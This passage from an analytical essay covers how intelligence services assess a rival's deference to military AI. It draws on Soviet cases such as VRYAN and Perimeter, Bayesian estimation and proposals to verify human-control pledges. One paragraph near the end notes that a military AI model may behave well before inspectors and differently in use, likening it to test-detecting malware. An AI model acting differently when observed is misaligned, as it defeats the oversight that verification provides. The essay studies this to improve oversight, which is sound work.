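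Public assessments also leave out things that are plainly happening. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the new US threat assessment with those of 2024 and 2025. AI had become much more prominent, but the new assessment did not meaningfully discuss its use in disinformation or election interference, which had drawn much comment at the 2024 hearing. The European Union's foreign policy chief was still warning about AI in "cognitive warfare" the day before the 2026 hearing. Defense One noted that the Trump administration had meanwhile been dismantling work against misinformation. An agency's omissions may therefore reflect its government's priorities as well as its knowledge.

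Current judgements are secret and nobody can yet check them, so the best available test is how earlier ones turned out. Western governments had to judge Soviet automation in three cases, and later learned part of the truth about each.

### The Soviet lead in cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. Soviet ideologists denounced it in the early 1950s, but by 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. John Ford, a CIA analyst who followed Soviet science, warned American officials that Moscow might use computer networks to run its economy far more efficiently.

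In October 1962, Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned in a memo that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries controlled by self-teaching computers. The historian Slava Gerovitch quotes the memo in *InterNyet* (2008).

Soviet scientists did propose something like this. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer specialist, suggested a network that the armed forces and civilian planners would share. The military rejected it and Kitov lost his post. Viktor Glushkov, who led a computing institute in Kyiv, then designed a national network to collect economic data and help manage production. In 1970, the year given in Schlesinger's memo, the Politburo (the party's top decision-making body) declined to fund the full plan. Ministries and factories instead installed separate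 systems, many of which could not exchange data.

Ford was right about what Soviet planners wanted but wrongly treated an official goal as a forecast. The plan met political resistance because ministries were reluctant to share control of their information. An outsider reading the party programme would have seen the enthusiasm for computers but missed the officials who stood to lose from them.

This was also the easiest of the three cases to settle, because the prediction gave a date and described something large. By 1970 no computer-run economy existed, so the forecast had clearly failed, even before archives and memoirs explained why. But the case concerned economic management and does not directly show how well the CIA judged automation in Soviet military headquarters.

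### What photographs could correct

American estimates of Soviet weapons had been badly wrong a few years earlier, and aerial and satellite photographs corrected them. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American agencies projected between 1955 and 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. U-2 spy plane flights over aircraft factories helped the CIA lower the estimate by 1958.

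The error over missiles was larger. An estimate of December 1957 allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when the actual number was four. Until satellite photographs taken during 1961 removed most of the doubt, agencies read the same evidence in opposite ways. When Soviet missile tests paused in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy saw a sign of unsolved problems, while the Air Force thought the missile worked and deployment had begun.

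Estimates made before the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, had been better. Between 1954 and March 1957, analysts expected the first operational missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959. A dramatic success in one field led them to expect faster progress in another, and a fast air campaign could have the same effect on judgements about AI today.

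The photographs showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not why it had built them. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise a Pentagon-funded study by the contractor BDM, which interviewed senior Soviet officers and officials in the early 1990s. According to the study, the defence industry used its political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed services had requested, including some they did not want. American analysts who missed this exaggerated how aggressive Soviet intentions were. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded about the industry's role. If the study is right, an analyst could count a rival's AI systems exactly and still wrongly conclude that its officers had wanted them.

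### VRYAN, the model that scored Soviet power

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, developed a computer model to warn of conditions in which the United States might attack. The model began running in 1979 under the name VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account is the 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, based partly on secret sources.

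The model held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The software scored Soviet power against American power, which it fixed at 100. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but wanted 70 to allow a margin. In 1984 the score was 45, above the threshold of 40 that they treated as critical. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

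The score would depend heavily on the weights, so a leader who trusted it would in practice be trusting the specialists who had chosen them. In an invented example, the Soviet Union rates 80 on military strength, 50 on its economy and 30 on technology. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give it a score of 61, which is just safe. Weights of 20, 30 and 50 per cent give it 46, which is unsafe.

The same name also covered a spying campaign. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. KGB stations abroad received lists of warning signs, including movements of gold on Wall Street and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they found nothing.

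Officers in the London station who worked on these reports did not believe that an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also suspected that the station had added to the alarm by sending worrying reports to satisfy headquarters. An outsider reading the reports would have misjudged what the officers thought, and the officers were obeying their superiors rather than a computer.

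### How the West found out

American agencies learned about the spying campaign before they learned about the computer model. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB colonel in London, escaped to Britain in July 1985, and American officials received a restricted report on the campaign that October. They received information about the model in the spring of 1987, eight years after the model began running and about three years after the score of 45. CIA analysts then judged that the model probably existed and might have contributed to the war scare.

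A 1988 intelligence estimate accepted the reporting on VRYAN, but in an annex that very few people could read. The main estimate on Soviet nuclear forces, issued to a wider readership in December 1988, still repeated the older doubts about whether Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack.

The FBI had seen earlier signs. From 1982 it noticed Soviet spies in the United States trying harder to obtain American military plans, and in 1983 and 1984 it saw Czechoslovak officers doing the same. It did not detect the large VRYAN unit inside the KGB's American station, and its observations never reached the analysts writing the national estimates. Similar signs could be useful today, because a model needs data and the questions a rival's spies ask may reveal which data. But the questions alone would not show that the rival relies on a model, since frightened leaders would have asked many of the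 same ones without a computer.

### Whether the Politburo believed the score

The Board wrote that the extent to which VRYAN was driving the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". The Politburo had approved the concept and reportedly received results every month, which suggests that VRYAN mattered. Nearly all the top leaders had also trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a scientific-looking number would appeal to them. This appeal is a plausible motive for deferring to the model, but it isn't evidence that any of them did.

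On the other side, the model apparently had no connection to military plans, and the Board found no sign that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on its results. According to one account, whose source is redacted in the declassified text, the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. No known score fell that low, and the leaders' restraint at 45 doesn't show whether they would have followed such a rule.

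Soviet leaders also had reasons for alarm that did not depend on a computer. They were watching an American military build-up, and NATO was about to base missiles in West Germany that they believed could reach Moscow in minutes. In an American simulation that approximated VRYAN, Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. A careful general might have reached a similar conclusion without a computer.

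Because the model's output matched the leaders' own fears, the leaders' behaviour could not show which they were following. To find out, an analyst would have needed a record of what the Politburo did after a month in which the two disagreed, such as one when the score improved while Andropov grew more worried. VRYAN belongs at level 1 on the scale of delegation because it displayed an assessment and left people to choose what to do. Even full knowledge of its design would not have revealed how much weight the leaders gave that assessment.

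American analysts misjudged the war scare in 1984, three years before they knew about the model. This was a separate error about how worried Soviet leaders were, not how far they relied on software.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet retaliation system, was meant to send the launch order even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Development began in 1974, flight tests ran from 1979 to 1986, and the system entered service in January 1985. It therefore played no part in the war scare of 1983, although popular accounts sometimes conflate the two.

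Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, described how it operated. A senior official first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and between about 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, on the assumption that people who could order retaliation were still alive. If the links were down, it passed launch authority to the duty officers in a deep bunker.

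Those officers could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. In this account, software controlled the transfer of launch authority to the officers, who then decided whether to use it. The transfer was at level 4 or 5 on the scale of delegation. But the officers would be underground and cut off from Moscow, with a machine signal indicating that their leaders were probably dead. The system's design could not show how often officers in that position would refuse to launch.

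Yarynich also thought that Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Soviet leaders did feel the pressure of such a decision. An officer told the BDM interviewers that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button during a 1972 exercise, and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" A rival that discovered Perimeter might have concluded that it made accidental war more likely, when it could have reduced the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

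### What Washington knew about release authority

On 15 February 1990, five years after Perimeter entered service, the Board wrote that there was "no evidence that nuclear release authority has devolved" to the General Staff or the commanders of nuclear forces. The dates and the wording make this less clearly an error than it looks.

The sentence is in the present tense, so it covers a time when Perimeter existed. On the next page, the Board concluded that release authority had depended on a rapid succession of ailing leaders, but that conclusion covers only 1980 to 1984. Perimeter was not yet in service then, so its existence does not disprove that conclusion. Nor does the system necessarily contradict the present-tense sentence, because in normal times authority remained with the political leaders. It would pass to the bunker only after someone had switched the system on and its conditions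 had been met. "No evidence" also describes what the agencies had found, which could be accurate even if they had missed the system.

The Board added that if the leaders did not start the authorisation procedure, the Soviet arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless". This claim is harder to reconcile with Perimeter, because from January 1985 it would have been wrong in any crisis in which a leader had switched the system on. However, the passage comes from a discussion of why the Soviet Union had felt vulnerable in earlier years.

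American analysts knew about the problem that Perimeter addressed. They had reports that after Brezhnev died in November 1982, the Soviet military was considerably anxious about who could authorise a launch. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, had publicly asked whether old and sick leaders could make the decision in time. The Board thought Ogarkov might have been hinting at the need to predelegate launch authority to the General Staff.

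The motive was visible, so an analyst could reasonably have judged that there was a fair chance a backup system existed. The command rockets would have been weaker evidence of delegation than they seem, because the United States had a similar rocket system for transmitting orders, and a test launch would not have shown who could give those orders. The public still can't tell how much the agencies knew, because censors removed text next to the passage on release authority.

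### Why the insiders disagreed

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, officers who should have known whether it could launch its missiles automatically gave conflicting answers. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that a system existed which, once someone had activated it in a crisis, would launch all the missiles automatically if its sensors detected an attack. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on strategy, said the same year that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous.

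In 1993 Vitaly Katayev, a senior official who dealt with the defence industry, said that the system was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but that people had to activate it. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic version on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the automatic system that he later described as real.

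The insiders may have been talking about different things. Engineers had considered a fully automatic trigger, but the military fielded command rockets with people in the chain, so one insider could truthfully deny the automatic system while another truthfully confirmed the rockets. A similar difference could explain Katayev's date, since flight tests had begun in 1979 and a person close to the programme might count a working prototype as operational. Secrecy would have added to the confusion by limiting each official's knowledge to one part of the project.

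Faulty memory and personal motives could account for the rest. Burr and Savranskaya report that BDM's own analysts acknowledged distortions from the passage of time and selective recall. A retired general may also want to make the old deterrent sound formidable or its builders sound responsible. The interviewers still valued the conversations because written records rarely show why someone made a decision.

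Outside experts also revised their accounts. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, described Perimeter to The New York Times in 1993 as an automated system that could send launch orders after a strike on Moscow. By 2007 he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was operational, and more recent accounts generally include a human in the final step. The system's existence is now well established, but exactly how it divides work between officers and machine is known only from a few people's descriptions.

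### Which sources settled what

| Case | What settled the main question | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet cybernetics | The forecast date passed, and no computer-run economy existed | How far the warnings reflected military automation |
| Bombers and missiles | Photographs from aircraft and satellites | Why the Soviet Union built what it did |
| VRYAN | Gordievsky and other secret sources | Whether the Politburo followed the score |
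| Perimeter | Former insiders and a later official confirmation | Whether the duty officers would have launched |

Photographs settled questions of quantity. To learn about VRYAN and Perimeter, intelligence services needed people who had worked inside the systems, and those people could establish that the systems existed and roughly how they worked. None of the sources established how far anyone deferred to them. The Politburo members who received VRYAN's results could have said, but the public record contains no reliable account from them. Perimeter's duty officers could only have predicted their own behaviour, since the situation it was built for never arose.

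Better collection might have shortened the delays. The Board complained that, despite years of disagreement about the war scare, the agencies never issued a comprehensive set of requests for information that might have resolved the disagreement. A service that wants to know whether foreign officers reject AI advice has to ask its sources, because a source who knows the answer may not realise it is worth reporting.

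### Measured forecasts and a selected sample

Intelligence analysts have a better record on some other questions. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts did very well on both discrimination (how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't) and calibration (whether events given an 80 per cent chance, for example, happen about 80 per cent of the time). Their errors came mostly from too little confidence, and senior analysts scored higher on discrimination than junior ones.

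Those results may not carry over to judgements about a rival's AI. Mandel and Barnes could score a forecast only if its outcome later became clear, such as whether a government fell by December. How far a military currently defers to AI is hidden, and there is no set date by which the answer will become known. If a service made 30 judgements a year about how far foreign commands defer to software, and eventually learned the truth about one in 20, it would need about 67 years to collect 100 judgements it could score. Its analysts would also get little of the feedback that might help them improve.

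New technology also makes foreign militaries harder to judge. In 1983, a CIA review panel quoted by the Board studied failed estimates and found that each involved a break with the past and an outcome that at first seemed unlikely. A quick change in how a military's staff work with AI would be such a break. Analysts who score well in ordinary years may do so partly because most things stay the same.

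The three Soviet cases can't supply the missing error rate. They all come from one country that collapsed, after which its officials gave interviews and some of its archives opened, and they became famous because they were alarming or strange. If 15 of 20 judgements about foreign automation were right, but historians wrote about only one of those and three of the five errors, readers would see a failure rate of 75 per cent when the true rate was 25. The selection can also make the record look better than it was, because the known mistakes don't include systems that stayed secret and that no foreign analyst suspected.

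## Combining the evidence and testing a promise of human control

Nobody knows how often analysts judge foreign automation correctly, so they have no track record to fall back on when the evidence is mixed. They can still combine the evidence by a fixed rule, which lets a colleague who disagrees point to the number that seems wrong. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the odds after each observation:

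new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that delegation is high divided by the probability that it is low. A probability of 20 per cent therefore gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

### A worked estimate

The hypotheses come from the delegation scale and must be about one kind of decision in one command. This example uses the approval of air strikes at the main headquarters of an invented rival. "High delegation" means level 3 or above, where officers approve nearly everything or the software acts by itself, and "low delegation" means level 2 or below.

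The analyst then sets a *prior*, the probability of high delegation before considering the evidence. It can reflect what similar forces do and the rival's motives, such as distrust of its own officers. No one has a list of commands with their true levels of delegation, so the prior is largely a matter of judgement. Anything used to set the prior can't be counted again in later steps. For example, an analyst who raises the prior because of a purge can't treat an article about the same purge as new evidence.

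In this case the prior is 20 per cent. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how probable it would be under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Probability if high | Probability if low | Likelihood ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine: journals describe software that assigns targets | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Procurement: a contract for software that proposes targets | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 31% |
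| Tempo: twice as many targets a day as in the last war | 80% | 40% | 2 | 47% |
| Exercises: orders leave headquarters faster than last year | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 57% |

The final odds are 0.25 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is a probability of 1.35 ÷ 2.35, or 57 per cent. Together, four weak pieces of evidence have raised the probability of the hypothesis from 20 per cent to more than half.

The multiplication is valid only if each ratio would stay the same for an analyst who already knew the other evidence. Tempo and exercises probably fail that test, because a faster data network could explain both. Suppose 80 per cent of forces with high delegation have such a network, compared with 40 per cent of forces with low delegation, and that a campaign is fast if and only if the force has the network. In exercises, orders speed up 70 per cent of the time with the network and 20 per cent without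 it. These figures produce the ratios of 2 and 1.5 in the table. But once a fast campaign has shown that the network exists, orders would speed up 70 per cent of the time at either level of delegation, so the exercise adds no evidence about delegation. The analyst should therefore use a single ratio of 2 for both, which gives odds of 0.9 and an estimate of 47 per cent.

Many real cases lie in between. If the exercise included some units without the new network, it might keep a ratio of 1.2, giving an estimate of 52 per cent. Doctrine and procurement could also share a cause, such as a leader's campaign for AI. If they too were counted as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, the estimate would drop from 47 to 43 per cent.

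Rating sources can also lead to double counting. Intelligence officers use the alphanumeric Admiralty System to rate a source's reliability and its message's credibility, and they are supposed to judge the two independently. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) cites experiments in which officers treated the two as strongly correlated and gave more weight to credibility. An analyst who already suspects high delegation will find a report of careless approvals credible, and may then rate an unknown source as reliable because of it. Using that rating as further evidence of high delegation would count the analyst's original suspicion as evidence.

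### Signals and indices

The ratios in the table also depend on the rival not having arranged the evidence for foreign readers. In 1970, the American political scientist Robert Jervis offered a way to think about this problem by distinguishing *signals* from *indices*. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that governments can easily send signals of their intentions, whatever they really intend. Indices are behaviour that is too burdensome to fake, or too much a part of how a government works. Snyder notes that scholars now commonly call the two "cheap talk" and "costly signals".

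An article about the commander's final authority is a signal, since it costs the same to print whether officers reject a third of the software's proposals or almost none. A 12-minute review of every target in wartime is closer to an index, because it slows a force down. Evidence is more informative when it is harder to fake than to produce honestly. A parade of AI-guided drones is expensive, but a force at level 2 can afford one as easily as a force at level 4, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.

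An index can also lose its value once a rival learns that foreigners are watching it. Response times, for example, would lose their value if an engineer added a pause.

How far to lower a ratio depends on what the rival wants outsiders to believe. In the invented case, all the evidence points towards high delegation. If the rival wants to look modern, it could have ordered the journal articles to give that impression, so their ratio falls to 1. It could have exaggerated the contract, but it did spend the money, so the procurement ratio might fall to 1.3. The targets were hit, so the tempo ratio stays at 2. The odds become 0.25 × 1.3 × 2 = 0.65, and the estimate falls from 47 to 39 per cent. If the rival wants to look careful instead, it had no reason to stage any of this evidence, and the estimate should stay at 47 per cent.

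Missing evidence should be weighed in the same way. Suppose an uncensored newspaper would report careless approvals in 40 per cent of deferential forces and in no careful ones. Finding no such report would have a ratio of 0.6. If censorship cut the 40 per cent to 5 per cent, the ratio would be 0.95, and the absence of a report would be very weak evidence that the force is careful.

Analysts also differ over which indicators deserve attention. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and an organisation's interests and practices influence which indicators observers find credible, so political leaders and intelligence agencies may look at different evidence about the same adversary. Writing down the indicators and their ratios beforehand guards against hindsight and also makes this selectivity easier to notice. Formal methods don't remove the problem of deception. Pope,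 Jøsang and McAnally (2006) worked on a mathematical version of the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. They note that how well such models resist deception depends partly on how they handle unreliable sources.

### A range, and the cost of being wrong

With a prior of 20 per cent, the corrected estimate is 39 or 47 per cent, depending on the rival's motive. Changing the prior makes a larger difference. A colleague who started at 10 per cent and accepted the lower ratios would reach 22 per cent, while one who started at 30 per cent and accepted the higher ones would reach 61 per cent. The analyst should therefore report a range of about 20 to 60 per cent and explain that most of its width comes from the prior.

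To decide what to do with a range like that, a minister could use the approach that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed in its 1990 review of the Soviet war scare. On questions of great importance, the Board wanted analysts to set out each major interpretation in full. They would then estimate the probability that it is correct, in terms as rough as "two to one", and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it.

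The Board offered three interpretations of the war scare. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to slow the American build-up, exaggerating the American threat because of a power struggle and a weak economy, or genuinely afraid of a first strike. The Board conceded that analysts in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda or a power struggle the most likely. But wrongly dismissing genuine fear was far more dangerous, because the United States might then hold exercises or move forces in ways that set off Soviet warning systems. During Able Archer, American officers avoided that danger by not responding to the Soviet alert, but the Board attributed this to instinct, since nobody had given them guidance.

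Listing alternatives is not enough. The 1984 estimates did contain some, but gave readers no warning of what a mistake would cost.

Here is how the same method could apply to the invented rival, with the 39 per cent divided between level 3 and the levels above it.

| Scenario | Probability | Danger of wrongly rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers study proposals and reject some (levels 0 to 2) | 61% | A government gives up on warnings that would have worked, or delegates more itself |
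| Officers approve nearly everything (level 3) | 34% | It relies on officers to catch a false alarm that they will pass on |
| Software acts unless someone stops it (levels 4 and 5) | 5% | Its patrol comes under fire before anyone hears its radio warning |

Even the least likely scenario may determine the best action. If losing a patrol would be 50 times as bad as moving it farther from the rival's coast, moving it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an automatic attack exceeds 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, the patrol should move, even though the analyst thinks people probably control the rival's weapons.

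This reasoning, used carelessly, would justify any precaution against any imagined disaster, so the first row of the table matters as well. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that militaries might take humans out of the loop against their own wishes to keep pace with adversaries. A government that overestimates a rival's automation could start that process by mistake.

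The Board also endorsed earlier advice that every estimate should list the future developments that would change it. For the invented rival, these might include a leaked rule on review times, or a software fault that led several units to attack the same wrong target. Such a list helps counter what the Board says the British call "perseveration", the tendency to let early judgements affect later ones even after the evidence has changed.

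### What the pledges promise

Governments have already promised human control, mostly over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these promises. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made one in some form, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. But the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle.

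Promises of human control differ in wording and scope. In May 2026, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. That seems to cover the staff who assess a warning as well as the person who gives the order. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considered it a win that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence, but would not call it an agreement. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, yet it opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

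SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding even of basic terms such as "human in the loop". Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets. A leader who knows only what the AI system displays would technically satisfy the requirement for a human in the loop but would have no independent basis for a decision. On the delegation scale, the pledges rule out level 5 for a nuclear launch and arguably level 4, but not level 3.

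Making such a pledge is weak evidence, because a government can do so at almost any level of deference to AI. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) treats a commitment that adversaries cannot verify as cheap talk. It adds that such a commitment can still disadvantage a government that keeps it, because its forces accept slower decisions while the rival has no reason to change its behaviour.

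### Five quiet years

After a government makes a pledge, analysts can watch for breaches, and every year in which they find none should reduce their suspicion. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is breaking its pledge, and that they would have a 10 per cent chance each year of noticing if it were. The chance that they would miss the breach for five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Five years without noticing a breach would therefore lower the odds that the rival is breaking its pledge from 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) to 0.25 (0.43 × 0.59), which is still a probability of 20 per cent.

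| Chance of noticing a breach each year | Suspicion after five quiet years | Quiet years needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 104 |
| 10% | 20% | 20 |
| 30% | 7% | 6 |
| 50% | 1% | 4 |

Even these figures are optimistic, since they treat each year as an independent test. A rival that has found a good way to hide a breach will probably keep using it. Suppose that half of all violators hide so well that they are never detected, and that analysts have a 20 per cent chance each year of detecting each of the others. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 10 per cent. But after 20 quiet years the suspicion would be 18 per cent instead of 5, and more quiet years would barely lower it.

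The test is even weaker in peacetime. A headquarters that would approve every proposed target in a war may have few to approve before the fighting starts, and a promise about nuclear launch may go decades without a real test. For some promises, the chance of noticing a breach in a year of peace may be close to zero.

An apparent breach also needs careful interpretation. Suppose analysts would wrongly report a breach in 2 per cent of years when the rival was keeping its promise, and would report one five times as often when it was not. A single report would then raise the probability that the rival is breaking its promise from 30 per cent to 68 per cent. That is enough to justify asking for an explanation, but it is weak grounds for abandoning an agreement.

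### Why missiles were easier to inspect

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring their neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles had different warhead arrangements. Experts from either side could check such a measurement against an agreed standard.

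Most of the work was simpler. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, each side declared where its missiles were, reported when it destroyed any and shared flight-test data. Inspectors then visited the declared sites, where they mainly counted and measured lengths. Satellites and, presumably, spies had to find any undeclared sites. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) recounts that INF inspectors also examined serial numbers and watched missiles being destroyed.

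Software has no equivalent of a neutron count. Küsters and Conradie point out that two AI systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently because of how their developers trained them. Researchers are developing methods to explain how neural networks reach their outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet provide evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. An engineer can also change software minutes after the inspectors leave, whereas building a missile takes a factory. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, observes that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that a person otherwise flies by remote control.

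Lin draws the strongest conclusion from these differences, which is that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can't see into a data centre, inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing unless they see its code, and a determined government could disguise the code.

The comparison slightly overstates how much harder AI makes verification, however, because the treaties limited missiles and their inspectors did not have to establish who could order a launch. A full count of Soviet missiles would not have revealed that Perimeter could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. A pledge of human control is a promise about procedure, which would have been hard to verify before AI too. Verification alone also doesn't keep a treaty in force, and New START expired in February 2026.

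### Sealed records of each attack

The physicist Jürgen Altmann accepts much of Lin's case. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he calls it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack by itself. ICRAC (2018), a committee of researchers that campaigns for robot arms control, agrees. Altmann and Mark Gubrud therefore propose checking after each attack that a human controlled it.

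Under their scheme, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records when it fired. A program then computes a *hash* of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash. The station sends its hash to the weapon immediately after the attack, and the weapon's stored copy is evidence that the two were in contact.

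The armed forces keep the records, and an international body collects only the hashes. Months later, the body asks for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again, and if they match the stored ones, nobody has changed the records since the attack. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks.

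A headquarters could seal its log of AI proposals in the same way. If the log showed only that an officer had approved each strike, North and South would both pass. If it also had to include review times and rejections, inspectors could tell them apart.

A hash protects a record only after the record exists, so South could enter false information from the start. Its officer could leave each proposal on the screen for 12 minutes without reading it. But 60 proposals would then take the whole 12-hour shift, and South would lose the speed it gained by deferring. If the officer opened several at once, the log would show the overlap. Software that invented the whole log would be harder to catch, and Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

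A force that left strikes out of the log would risk detection. If it omitted 5 per cent of its strikes, and inspectors looked up 60 strikes that they knew about from satellite images or witnesses, the chance that at least one was missing would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that the force can't predict which strikes outsiders will see.

For nuclear weapons, a check after the attack comes too late. The nearest substitute would be sealed records of false alarms and exercises, which could show whether officers questioned a warning or passed it on. Air defence is another gap, because ICRAC treats strictly defensive systems separately where humans would react too slowly to save lives. These systems are the most likely to operate at levels 4 and 5.

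### Visits and demonstrations

Altmann also recommends inspecting bases and observing manoeuvres. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by Gubrud and Altmann, proposes extending routine inspections to the places where militaries develop, test and make autonomous weapons. Visitors to a headquarters could at least count desks to learn the number of reviewers, which strike counts don't show. That number sets the maximum time reviewers could spend on each proposal, but officers with plenty of time may still approve everything at a glance.

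Visitors might also check what the software can do. CSET's *AI Verification* focuses on whether a system contains AI and which functions that AI could command. If the targeting software has no connection to the weapons, it can't fire them, which rules out levels 4 and 5 until somebody connects it. To visitors, the software would look the same at level 2 as at level 3, whether or not it is connected.

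A demonstration could test deference directly if the visitors planted errors in the software's advice. Suppose careful officers would catch the errors 90 per cent of the time and deferential ones 20 per cent. If the visitors initially put the probability of deference at 30 per cent, seeing the officers catch the errors would lower it to 9 per cent. But a deferential headquarters has a strong reason to prepare for the test. If it could stage a pass 70 per cent of the time, and its officers still caught the errors in 20 per cent of the remaining cases, the same result would lower the probability only to 27 per cent. If the visitors chose the day and the officers, successful staging might fall to 20 per cent of cases, and a pass would then lower the probability to 15 per cent.

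The AI model, too, may behave well in front of inspectors but differently in use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this risk to malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment and activates only on a real target.

Two other proposals would reveal less about how far a military defers to AI. Limits on military computing power are easier to check, since chips and electricity use leave physical traces, but a headquarters needs the same chips whether or not its officers read the AI's proposals. Küsters and Conradie also suggest that states report errors caused by military AI, on the model of the 1972 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union reported dangerous encounters at sea. A report that embarrassed the government filing it would be convincing evidence, but the embarrassment would also make governments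 slow to file.

A better-worded pledge would help with all of these checks. Küsters and Conradie recommend a minimum review period before anyone can act on an AI proposal. If the rival promised five minutes, a single strike 90 seconds after an unforeseeable target appeared would be strong evidence of a breach. Outsiders can sometimes measure that delay without the rival's help, but they can't measure whether control was "meaningful". Officers could still wait out the five minutes without thinking, but they would no longer lack the time to think. Küsters and Conradie argue that urgency did not rule out a review in the strike on the Iranian school or in the known targeting errors in Gaza.

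### Whether a rival would agree

Military secrecy is the obvious obstacle. Sealed hashes reveal nothing useful by themselves, but the full records would eventually show outsiders what a force's sensors can see and how its staff choose targets. Altmann expects that delaying their release by some months, though probably not much more than a year, would remove most of their military value, but admits nobody knows whether states would hand them over. No authority could compel them to. Küsters and Conradie note that such arrangements depend on reputation and the prospect of future dealings, which may matter little in a war.

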